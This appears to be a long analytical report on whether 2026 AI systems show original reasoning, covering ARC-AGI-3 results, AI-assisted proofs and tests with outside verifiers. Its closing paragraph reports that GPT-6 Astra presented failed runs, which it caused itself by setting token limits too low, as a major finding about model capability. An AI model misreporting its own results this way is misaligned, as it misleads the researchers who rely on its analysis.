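ARC Prize doesn't say which harness produced Fable 5.2's higher score, but it was presumably the adapter. The harness can change which model scores highest. Fable 5.2 leads by 11 points when models have to rely on their own notes, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads by two points when they can use their usual memory.

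Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that Astra needed a proprietary harness, which rival developers can't use, to get the higher scores. This would be a serious objection if the harness included help specific to the games. But according to The Decoder, Chollet accepts general-purpose settings if the company didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3, any of its customers can use them, and ARC Prize reports both the settings and the cost. He acknowledges that different settings make models harder to compare.

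A harness can also contain its developers' knowledge of particular games. With the same hand-designed harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. So we may learn little about the model from a high score with a custom harness, especially on the public games. One such system, Tycho, had already reached 100% on the public games in July 2026, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

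### Notes, tools and short traces

Astra's notes show how it put a new game into a form it could use for planning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes a compact notation that the model developed as it played. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", lists a sequence of changes to two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Other notes record where each control was, which rules Astra had found and what it was about to do. Opus 5 had also translated games into algebra, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise.

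These notes are better evidence about reasoning than most traces. In the Standard harness, the model lost anything it had worked out privately unless it wrote it down, so any plan that lasted several turns had to be in the notes. In the maze experiments, by contrast, networks gave correct answers after traces about a different maze. A direct test would be to change a coordinate or a planned move in Astra's notes and see whether its play changes accordingly.

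In another setup, Astra could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find a path, then added others to handle combat and moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened in the game. This resembles LLM-Modulo, except that the model built the planner and the check itself. ARC Prize rightly treats this as the performance of a model with tools, since the people who set the human baseline had none. The 99.9% score did not depend on these programs.

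Astra also needed less experience of each game than most people. At its highest effort setting and with the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so players who gave up don't inflate it. But people earned $5 for each game they completed, and ARC Prize describes no reward for using fewer actions. Astra also had no limit on how long it could think before acting. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%, so a score of 100% is much higher than average human play.

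Astra compares less favourably with people on cost. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game, plus the bonus.

A more puzzling result is that Astra hardly needed its reasoning setting when it could use the adapter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
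| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With reasoning effort turned off, Astra still keeps what it learned from reinforcement learning. It can also still work things out over a game that lasts hundreds of moves, because each move produces new information and the conversation records what it has tried. The 96.7% therefore shows that Astra didn't need long private traces before its moves, but it doesn't show that Astra played without reasoning.

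The same row complicates OpenAI's explanation of the harness effect. With reasoning off, the model should have little private reasoning to preserve, yet the adapter still raised its score by more than 60 points. Better handling of the game's history may account for most of that gain. In the Standard harness, the model did worse at low effort than with reasoning off. It may have put its conclusions in private text at low effort, which the harness then deleted, and written them in visible notes when reasoning was off.

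A skill that works without a long reasoning trace fits the idea that training compiles reasoning into the parameters. The skill is harder to describe as retrieving solutions, because the games and their levels were new. Training could have stored a general method for exploring a game, guessing its rules and testing the guess.

### Rules or plans

ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they succeeded. The finding suggests that discovering the rules was a greater obstacle than planning with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results fit this explanation, since the model planned well when the prompt stated the rules but failed these games, where it had to discover them.

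*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) makes a related argument, that success in ARC-AGI-3 depends more on perception than on planning. A person sees a moving object at once, whereas a model that receives a grid as text has to find the object among 4,096 numbers. The Decoder drew the opposite conclusion from Opus 4.6's score of 97.1% on one game with a hand-made harness. That score showed that a model could read at least one game well enough to win, but it doesn't settle the matter, because the harness may have helped the model read the game. OpenAI's experiment is more informative for stronger models, because the extra memory alone nearly tripled the score of a model that still received a text version of each grid.

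ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a better test of learning unfamiliar rules than of searching for a difficult plan. Its later levels do require planning, and a model that completes all of them in few moves can't be relying on trial and error alone. But a high score doesn't show whether the model could also solve the hardest Sokoban boards or find the shortest plan in Blocksworld.

### Practice on similar games

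ARC-AGI-3's format was public before Anthropic and OpenAI finished the models that did well on it. Games of this kind suit RLVR because software can generate them in large numbers and detect when a player has won. Training on thousands of them could teach a model which controls to try first and which rules are common. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes this kind of targeted training as plausible for Opus 5. Anthropic hasn't explained the gain, and there is no evidence that it trained Opus 5 on the test games themselves.

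One way to check is to test the models on similar games made by someone else, such as Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, about the same as Anthropic's Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3, though it was well ahead of Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3. Its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was also far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.

Opus 5 performed very differently on two of Ning's games. In a puzzle with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making its first move, so it must have got them from somewhere else or guessed them from the look of the game. In another game, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on data specific to the genre.

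Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that a single game is weak evidence, and he is right. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, despite a far lower total, so one bad result on Witness could be an isolated lapse. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had improved across Witness as a whole, but by much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Kamradt and Ning both accept that Opus 5 became better at unfamiliar games in general, but they disagree about how much of its jump on ARC-AGI-3 came from practice on that type of game. These results are only for Opus 5, so they don't show how much of the later, near-perfect scores would carry over to other games.

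OpenAI's examples from commercial games suggest some transfer. GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. The training data probably included a lot about the first game, but the model could not have memorised that challenge.

The doubt about practice matters more under Chollet's definition than in an ordinary test, because the definition divides skill by all the experience behind it. The action score counts only experience within the game. If two players each learn a new game in 20 moves, but one has spent years on similar games, they get the same score, even though the experienced player was less efficient by Chollet's definition. ARC Prize chose people without regard to their puzzle experience. The companies don't disclose how many games their models practised on, so no outsider can calculate how efficiently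 the models acquired the skill.

Even if Astra had practiced on similar games, stored answers would not explain its result, because the semi-private games were hand-made and a model had to discover what was different about each one. Such practice could explain how Astra learned to do this so well, and the result would then be a narrower achievement than learning any unfamiliar task. It would still contradict the claim that the model can only complete patterns from games it was trained on.

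### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition for systems that work offline on limited hardware. In 2025 the best entry solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at about $0.20 per puzzle. On December 4, 2026, the foundation announced that four teams had passed 85%, the threshold for the grand prize. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, using open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). In the ARC-AGI-3 competition, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56% and Chen came second, 1.4 points behind.

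These entries probably did not succeed through leaked answers, because the competition games are private. But their developers built them for ARC, so their scores are weaker evidence of general ability than a similar score from a general-purpose model. The 2025 winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles, so in Chollet's terms, much of their skill came from experience.

Much simpler systems can solve some of the puzzles with almost no stored knowledge. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without a neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time on each. A system like this can't be retrieving solutions from web text, so some ARC puzzles can be solved by search, as Chollet intended.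 The result also shows that a system can solve some of them without being able to do much else.

### A closed format

ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. In its September post on Astra, which Chollet reviewed, the foundation called the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's games have fixed rules, definite goals and no randomness. A player who works out the rules can predict exactly what each action will do, which is seldom true outside a game.

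The foundation also expects a future AGI to solve ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, where the best score is still 81.2%. That requirement is questionable, because the Standard harness deletes a model's reasoning after every move and so tests note-taking as much as reasoning. The limits of the format are a better reason for caution, and they would remain even if a model scored 100% in both harnesses.

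ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target what the organisers call the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not just known ones.

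## Olympiad problems and new proofs as evidence of original reasoning

Unsolved problems in mathematics may require new ideas, and in 2026 AI systems settled several famous ones. Until then, most of the evidence about mathematical reasoning came from exams, where models can rely more on retrieval.

### What each kind of problem rules out

On a test with short numerical answers, a model can be right by luck, through a flawed argument or because it has seen the problem before. A new exam rules out only the last. Harder questions with less guessable answers help, but models now get nearly all of those right too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems whose answers a program can check, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 83.0%.

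In an olympiad, the markers read the whole proof, so a correct number with a bad argument earns few points. The organisers also look for unpublished problems, so a model shouldn't be able to copy a solution. It can still retrieve a method, because the web has thousands of worked solutions to earlier problems. Contestants also know that each problem has a fairly short solution that needs only school mathematics, so trying the standard techniques one after another will sometimes succeed.

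The solver of an open problem doesn't know whether the statement is true, which branch of mathematics has the right tools, or whether those tools exist yet. If the problem really is open, there is no complete solution to retrieve. But the parts of a solution may be scattered through the literature, and a problem can stay open because few people have tried it.

### From low marks to gold in four months

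Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, tested 11 reasoning models on the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. They ran the test within hours of the contest, before solutions could enter any training data, and graded the written proofs. The marks were very low, although leading reasoning models were already doing well on the AIME, which asks only for short answers. A high score on short answers evidently didn't mean that a model could write a sound proof. We might expect this from training that checks only the final answer.

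That July, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which has six problems worth seven points each. Willison (2025) notes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 out of 42. About one in ten human contestants won gold.

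The IMO certified Google's result, but OpenAI did not enter and arranged its own marking, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). OpenAI had three former medallists grade each proof and agree on the score. Alexander Wei of OpenAI, quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, said the model worked under the contestants' rules, in two four-and-a-half-hour sessions without tools or internet access.

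Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, whereas Google DeepMind's silver-medal systems of 2024 needed people to translate the problems into a formal language first. Luong and Lockhart (2025) describe additional reinforcement learning for the 2025 model on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. Google also gave the model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general advice on IMO questions. OpenAI disclosed less. Wei described general-purpose methods, and Pakistan Today's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad* adds that the model used extra computation while answering.

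The gold-level scores show that models could write complete proofs for problems they had not seen. They don't show how much of this ability came from reinforcement learning, because both companies changed several things at once. Google's collection of solutions could also have made it easier for the model to retrieve a suitable technique. DeepSeekMath-V2 later solved as many of these problems, so at least one published training method can reach this standard.

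At the time, Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, thought AI was less than a year from helping to solve open research problems, the South China Morning Post reported. A famous open problem was solved ten months later.

### "Solved" problems that were already in the literature

Earlier, in October 2025, OpenAI executive Kevin Weil wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found papers in which other people had already solved the problems, and Weil deleted the post.

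Finding those papers was useful, since Bloom had missed them, but it was literally retrieval. Retrieval would be less obvious if a model reproduced the argument of a forgotten proof in its training text without citing it, and people might then mistake the result for a discovery. A proof checker can't detect this. The newsletter writer mvidmar points out, about ten proofs that OpenAI released, that Lean (a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof) can't show whether somebody had already written the same argument.

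The best protection against mistaking a retrieved solution for a new one is to use problems that many specialists have studied, because they would probably know of any existing solution. This protection is strong for the unit distance problem but weak for the easier Erdős problems.

### Points one unit apart

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. A square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n pairs. Erdős did better by choosing another distance and rescaling the grid. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so a point well inside the grid has 16 others at distance √65. If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, we get about 8n unit pairs. Larger numbers with more such sums do better still, and Erdős reached

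n^(1 + c/log log n)

pairs, where c is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better. In 1984 three mathematicians proved that the number of pairs can't grow faster than n^(4/3). Neither bound improved much over the next four decades.

OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is above zero and doesn't shrink as n grows. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

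Sawin is one of nine mathematicians who explain the proof in *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues). Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system that extends ordinary fractions. Its degree, the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one element, is two. Erdős kept this field and used more and more primes, whereas the model used fields of higher and higher degree with a fixed set of primes.

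As the degree grows, an ordinary prime can split into more and more factors. With f pairs of factors and two choices for each pair, there are 2^f combinations, many of which lead to a step of length one. The number of steps has to outgrow other quantities that also increase with the degree, so the construction needs special fields in which those quantities stay small. Number theorists had known since the 1960s that such fields exist.

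Most parts of the proof were already known. Mathematicians had used these fields in coding theory and sphere packing, and the method for producing the steps resembles one that Ellenberg and Venkatesh published in 2007. Alon and colleagues say the main novelty is two lemmas that connect the number theory to the geometry. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming".

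Even so, the combination was hard to find. Sawin explains that if one keeps the degree fixed, the obvious generalisation of Erdős's grid gives the same bound as Erdős's for every field, so nothing suggests that changing the field would help. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had tried and failed to build a counterexample from a family of fields of bounded degree. He had thought of letting the degree grow but found it "very scary", because it involves many choices about the size of the primes, the size of the region and how much the primes should split.

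A proof like this resembles a classical plan, because a theorem applies only if certain conditions hold, and later steps rely on what it establishes. A model could retrieve a list of relevant theorems, but the theorems also have to fit together. Those in the unit distance proof fit together, and few of the possible choices would have worked. This is much stronger evidence of planning than the novelty of the result alone.

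The proof also has features that a copied argument would probably lack. The model used a weaker version of a published theorem about how primes split in these fields, so it had to do delicate balancing that the published theorem would have avoided. It also built its fields around the prime 3, although 2 makes the notation simpler.

Arul Shankar, who studied the trace, reports that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample. The model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the crucial one. The trace contains the abandoned attempts we would expect from a search, though a trace does not necessarily record how a model reached its answer.

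### How many hints an expert would need

Timothy Gowers, another contributor to the *Remarks*, suggests a way to measure how far a proof lies from existing knowledge. Suppose an expert receives hints encoded as a string of k bits and then needs time t to reconstruct the proof. The difficulty of the proof is roughly the smallest possible value of

2^k + t

The first term is 2^k because an expert without the hints could try every string of k bits. Common hints get short codes. For the unit distance proof, Gowers proposes three hints: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Sawin thought an expert would probably still need more help after the third. Gowers nevertheless guesses that the whole sequence of hints is fairly short, and much shorter than for Guth and Katz's proof on a related distance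 problem, which brought surprising new tools into the field.

On this measure, the model's proof is original but reasonably close to what experts knew. The measure is hard to apply fairly, though, because hints look more obvious to someone who already knows the answer. The hint "look for a counterexample" takes one bit, yet Gowers had thought about the problem without considering that approach because he was too confident that the conjecture was true.

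Melanie Matchett Wood goes further than Gowers. She believes that mathematicians with the right expertise would have found the counterexample if they had spent about as long looking for one as the nine spent studying the model's solution. But without the model's proof, nobody would have had a particular reason to bring them together. Bloom similarly explains that a human discoverer had to work seriously on the problem, doubt Erdős, persist with other number fields and know enough about them. The model's advantage may have been broad knowledge and patience more than unusual insight.

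The model's work still involves more than retrieval. Retrieval explains its knowledge, but working on a problem for a long time helps only if the model can try one approach after another and recognise the one that works.

### Three points with the same image

A polynomial map turns the coordinates of a point into new ones using only addition and multiplication. For example, one map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant describes how much it stretches or shrinks small regions around each point. The Jacobian conjecture held that if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. This would mean that if such a map never sends two nearby points to the same place, it never sends any two points to the same place.

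In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a three-dimensional counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with Claude Fable 5. The announcement also credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question, so people contributed more here than in the unit distance proof. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample by computer in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check with school algebra.

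Terence Tao (2026) concludes in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the map. He estimates that a map of this degree would ordinarily have to satisfy about 1,300 equations for its determinant to be constant, but three general polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust.

Tao also explains why the example works. The polynomial (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one in three ways, because any of the three roots can belong to the linear factor. Suppose we know that the linear factor's root is 1 and change both factors slightly. The product still has only one root close to 1, so we can tell which root belongs to the linear factor. Multiplying the two factors is therefore reversible for small changes, even though different pairs of factors can give the same product.

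This multiplication map has too many dimensions, so Tao fixes the scale of the factors and then takes a three-dimensional slice. Most slices have the wrong shape to give a counterexample, but one type is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space through polynomial changes of coordinates. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it.

The ingredients, which come from multiplying polynomials, are even more ordinary than those of the unit distance proof, but the choice of slice is new. Mathematicians worked out the geometric explanation after they had the formula, so we can't infer from it how the model found the formula. Tao's calculation rules out only a blind search, so the model may have started from the geometry or searched among maps with a helpful structure.

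In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) describes asking Claude, shortly after the announcement, what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample. Claude replied that no counterexample existed, so the model Cook used had evidently not learned of it in training. The exchange also shows that a discovery made with a model doesn't carry over to later conversations, which start from the same parameters unless the developer trains the model further.

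### Proofs that rule out every shortcut

A counterexample can come from trying many constructions until one works. For this reason, Gowers was relieved that OpenAI's model had disproved the unit distance conjecture rather than proved it, which he thought would have needed a major new idea. Six months later, models produced a proof of another result that a lucky search can't easily explain.

The determinant and the permanent are two formulas for a square grid of numbers. For the grid with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 13 × 13 grid, each formula has more than six billion terms. Gaussian elimination computes that determinant with a few thousand operations at most. Nobody knew a comparable shortcut for the permanent, and in 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that none exists. His conjecture is written VP ≠ VNP, where VP contains the formulas that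 can be computed efficiently by addition and multiplication, and VNP is a broader class that includes the permanent.

Proving it requires ruling out every efficient sequence of additions and multiplications, including ones nobody has thought of. Before 2026, the best results covered restricted cases. In 2021, three researchers proved that some problems are hard when additions and multiplications have to alternate in a limited pattern. They used existing tools and a trick for avoiding an old obstacle, according to Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Prove Certain Problems Are Truly Hard* (2022).

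On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an internal Claude model's 70-page proof of the full conjecture, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. OpenAI released its own proof about six hours later, and RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that the two proofs take different approaches. Both companies supplied versions in Lean. The short gap makes copying unlikely, but both models could have drawn on the same earlier research.

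It is harder to say which ideas in these proofs are new. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), many of that month's results share a framework based on the geometry of tensors (grids of numbers with any number of dimensions). Root.cz concludes that AI is now creating general mathematical tools as well as solving individual problems. But mathematicians studied the geometry of tensors long before 2026, so the shared framework could instead be a new use of old tools.

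The clearest example of a new idea comes from OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of 372 results the company released in October. The conjecture concerns equations that fix the difference between two unknowns, such as x − y = 3, in arithmetic that wraps around like a clock. The conjecture is that even when 99% of the equations can be true at once, finding values that satisfy just 1% of them is as hard as the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check.

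Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, says in Aaronson (2026), *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, that the innovation is a new code. A code here is a redundant way of writing information that lets a few spot checks detect errors. Her first reaction was that this one was "some alien craziness" rather than either of two codes familiar in the field. She later called it "Hadamard with a noise test", after a classic code. The construction therefore has an old ingredient, but retrieval is a poor explanation for it because a leading specialist did not recognise it.

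In other proofs, the new part is smaller and easier to separate from earlier work. A system that used an Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026) reports that the proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer. Its key step is a new inequality, derived from a special pairing of strings of zeros and ones.

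### New results from known methods

Some AI-assisted results were new, so they could not have been retrieved, but people developed most of the method behind them. One example concerns elliptic curves, which are equations such as y² = x³ − 2. This curve has the solution x = 3, y = 5, and a fixed rule generates further fractional solutions from it. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to generate infinitely many others in this way. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches raised the highest known rank from at least 29 to at least 32 between August and November 2026, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

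A new mathematical object is weak evidence of original reasoning when a known method can produce it. The record curves were new, so no model could have copied them from a paper, but the searchers already knew where to look and could check each candidate by calculation. The Jacobian counterexample is stronger evidence because no published method led to it.

OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, falls somewhere between retrieval and original reasoning. The company's agents proved that a solution can blow up in finite time, which settles a question with a million-dollar prize. Scientific American reports that the agents used an approach called forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. The main strategy was therefore already in the literature, but its inventors had not been able to finish the proof with it.

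For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by at most 246. Julia Stadlmann recently reduced this bound to 240, and GPT-6 Astra then helped reduce it to 186. A drop that large suggests more than routine adjustment, but we can't judge from its size how much of the method was new.

### Which part of the training deserves the credit

None of these results includes a comparison of the same model before and after RLVR. OpenAI attributes Astra's abilities to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. It says the unit distance proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model, and that it had neither trained the model specifically for mathematics nor built software to guide its search for a proof. Special software is therefore an unlikely explanation for this result, but we still can't separate the contributions of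 reinforcement learning, pretraining and the model's size.

The harness mattered more in other cases. Aaronson writes that the Navier–Stokes result took 10,000 agents and millions of dollars' worth of computation. The October results, by contrast, came from a single internal model, which used about three hours of heavy computation for each problem it solved. OpenAI tried it on about 4,000 problems, and it solved roughly 9% of them.

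The failures matter for judging the model's reliability, as Wood argues about the unit distance result, because announcements of proofs leave out the times a model was wrong. One of the October results, on the Hodge conjecture, had a sign error, and OpenAI retracted it. But failures elsewhere don't make a correct proof less original. A low success rate also isn't evidence of luck in the way it would be on the AIME, because a model can find a promising direction by chance but can't guess a long chain of steps that all have to be valid.

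The model's knowledge of number theory presumably comes mostly from text, since a reward for correct answers can't teach it what Golod and Shafarevich proved in 1964. Its persistence and its ability to keep a long argument consistent more likely come from reinforcement learning. In simpler tasks, reasoning models carried out far longer calculations than ordinary models did. The experiments with invented skills also suggest that RLVR can teach a model to combine what it knows, if it occasionally succeeds at the start.

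Still, the new proofs are compatible with sharpening in the broad sense. The base model might have been able to produce the unit distance proof once in a million attempts. At three hours of computation each, a million attempts run one after another would take more than 300 years. RLVR would then have made it practical to find a proof that the base model could already produce.

OpenAI or Anthropic could narrow the range of explanations by testing three models on the same open problems with the same amount of computation: a base model, that model after RLVR, and a copy of the base model trained further on written proofs without reinforcement learning. Lean could check the proofs, so lucky guesses would not count. The problems would need to be unsolved when training ended, because many of the 2026 proofs are now public and will appear in the training text of later models.

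## Whether the gains reach work that no program can check

Lean could check the new proofs, but no program can decide whether an experiment is worth running or whether a chart shows clearly what it is meant to show. Much useful work is like this, and it helps to test the idea that RLVR teaches a model to judge answers as a verifier would. If the model has learned to do this in general, it should improve even at work no program can check. An outside verifier should also add little on checkable problems, because it would mostly repeat the model's own judgements.

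### What an outside verifier still adds

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and keeps trying until it accepts one of its own answers. If it accepts every correct answer and rejects a share r of the wrong ones, its final answer is correct with probability

p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − r))

If p is 24%, a model that never rejects anything is right 24% of the time. Rejecting 90% of its wrong answers would raise this to 76%, and rejecting 99% would raise it to 97%. A perfect outside verifier rejects every wrong answer. So if adding a verifier greatly improves a model's results, the model can't have been very good at rejecting its own wrong answers.

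Valmeekam and colleagues ran this comparison on o1-preview in 2024. They gave it their hardest problems, first on its own and then in an LLM-Modulo loop with an outside verifier for up to ten rounds. The last column below is a calculated ceiling for the same number of independent attempts without feedback, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. The calculation assumes all problems in a set are equally hard, so the true ceiling is probably lower.

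| Task | o1-preview alone | With outside verifier | Rounds | Ceiling for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, plans of 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% | 7 | 85% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% | 7 | 61% |
| Colouring networks of 20 points | 64% | 94% | 10 | over 99.9% |
| Travel planning | 10% | 65% | 10 | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% | 4 | 15% |

In Blocksworld, o1-preview beat the ceiling for repeated guessing, so the verifier's objections probably helped it repair its plans. Repeated guessing could account for the Sokoban result. Either way, o1-preview could produce many correct answers with the verifier's help that it had failed to reach alone, so its own checking fell far short of the verifier's. The smaller o1-mini, which hardly ever proposed a good plan, improved only from 0.9% to 10% in Blocksworld.

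Newer models need an outside checker less, at least on old benchmarks. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, a language model translates a problem into PDDL, a classical planner searches for a plan, and a validator's error reports guide repairs to the translation. Across four PlanBench sets, this pipeline raised GPT-5.4's average score from 28% to 97.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, which already averaged about 97% on its own, gained only 0.1 points.

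We would expect Gemini's result if it had learned to judge plans as the validator does, but there are other explanations. A model that is right 97% of the time can gain at most three points, and it may write good plans at the first attempt without being able to judge bad ones. GPT-5.4's gain is also hard to interpret, because the pipeline supplies a search as well as a check. GPT-5.4 may also have run with little or no reasoning, since GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% without help.

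The pipeline can add little even when a model performs very poorly alone. On another benchmark's trip-planning problems, GPT-5.4 solved 5.3% alone and 3.3% with the pipeline. That result is not evidence that the model had internalized the checker for trips. The pipeline is better suited to long sequences of actions, and these problems mostly require fitting fixed constraints together.

*REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared two ways of using a verifier. Each model wrote a Python program that printed a plan, and a simulator replayed the plan up to the first illegal action. If the plan failed, the model got one more call, either to start afresh or to repair the plan by continuing from the last valid position. On 775 puzzles of the four kinds Apple had used, GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning solved 86.3% at first, 96.6% with a fresh start and 96.9% with a repair. Nearly all the benefit came from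 the verdict that the first plan had failed, since repair added only 0.3 points over a fresh start. Repair made more difference for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which rose from 81.3% to 84.1% with a fresh start and to 87.7% with a repair.

These models could evidently solve many of the puzzles they had failed. But they never saw the plans their programs printed and so could not check them, which makes the experiment weaker evidence about their judgement than the o1 results. Harder problems would be a fairer test of the newest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, failed nearly a third of the large competition tasks. If it could solve most of those after a few rounds of feedback from VAL, that would show that its own checking is still weak.

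### What carries over from mathematics

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics and on other tasks, including science questions, programming and following instructions. Most models that had improved in mathematics did not improve correspondingly on the other tasks. Because the models differed in many ways, the group also ran a controlled comparison, training copies of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some with reinforcement learning and others on worked solutions. The copies trained with reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, whereas those trained on worked solutions often lost general abilities.

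The controlled result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on mathematics only makes solutions to mathematics problems easier to retrieve. It also suggests that distillation causes some of the poor transfer among public models. But Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal activity and word choices much less than training on worked solutions did, so part of its advantage is that it preserved abilities the model already had. A program can also score most of the other tests, so the comparison is better evidence of transfer from one checkable field to another than of transfer to open-ended work.

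Rewarding small Qwen models for judging their own answers improved their writing and dialogue, which are closer to open-ended work. But those models had practised judging explicitly, which ordinary RLVR does not require.

Gains in the large commercial models are even harder to attribute to transfer from checkable tasks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to train models on tasks without exact answers. Developers can reward a model according to a written list of criteria, another model's evaluation or the agreement among its own answers. If a company has used such methods, its model may have become better at writing reports because it was trained to write them, not because training on mathematics improved its judgement.

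### Work that people have to grade

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as programming and data analysis, than at tasks that involved judgement.

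In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about what the models could do. The program ran correctly, so a test suite would not have caught the mistake. Catching it required judging whether the result made sense, which GPT-6 Astra failed to do.

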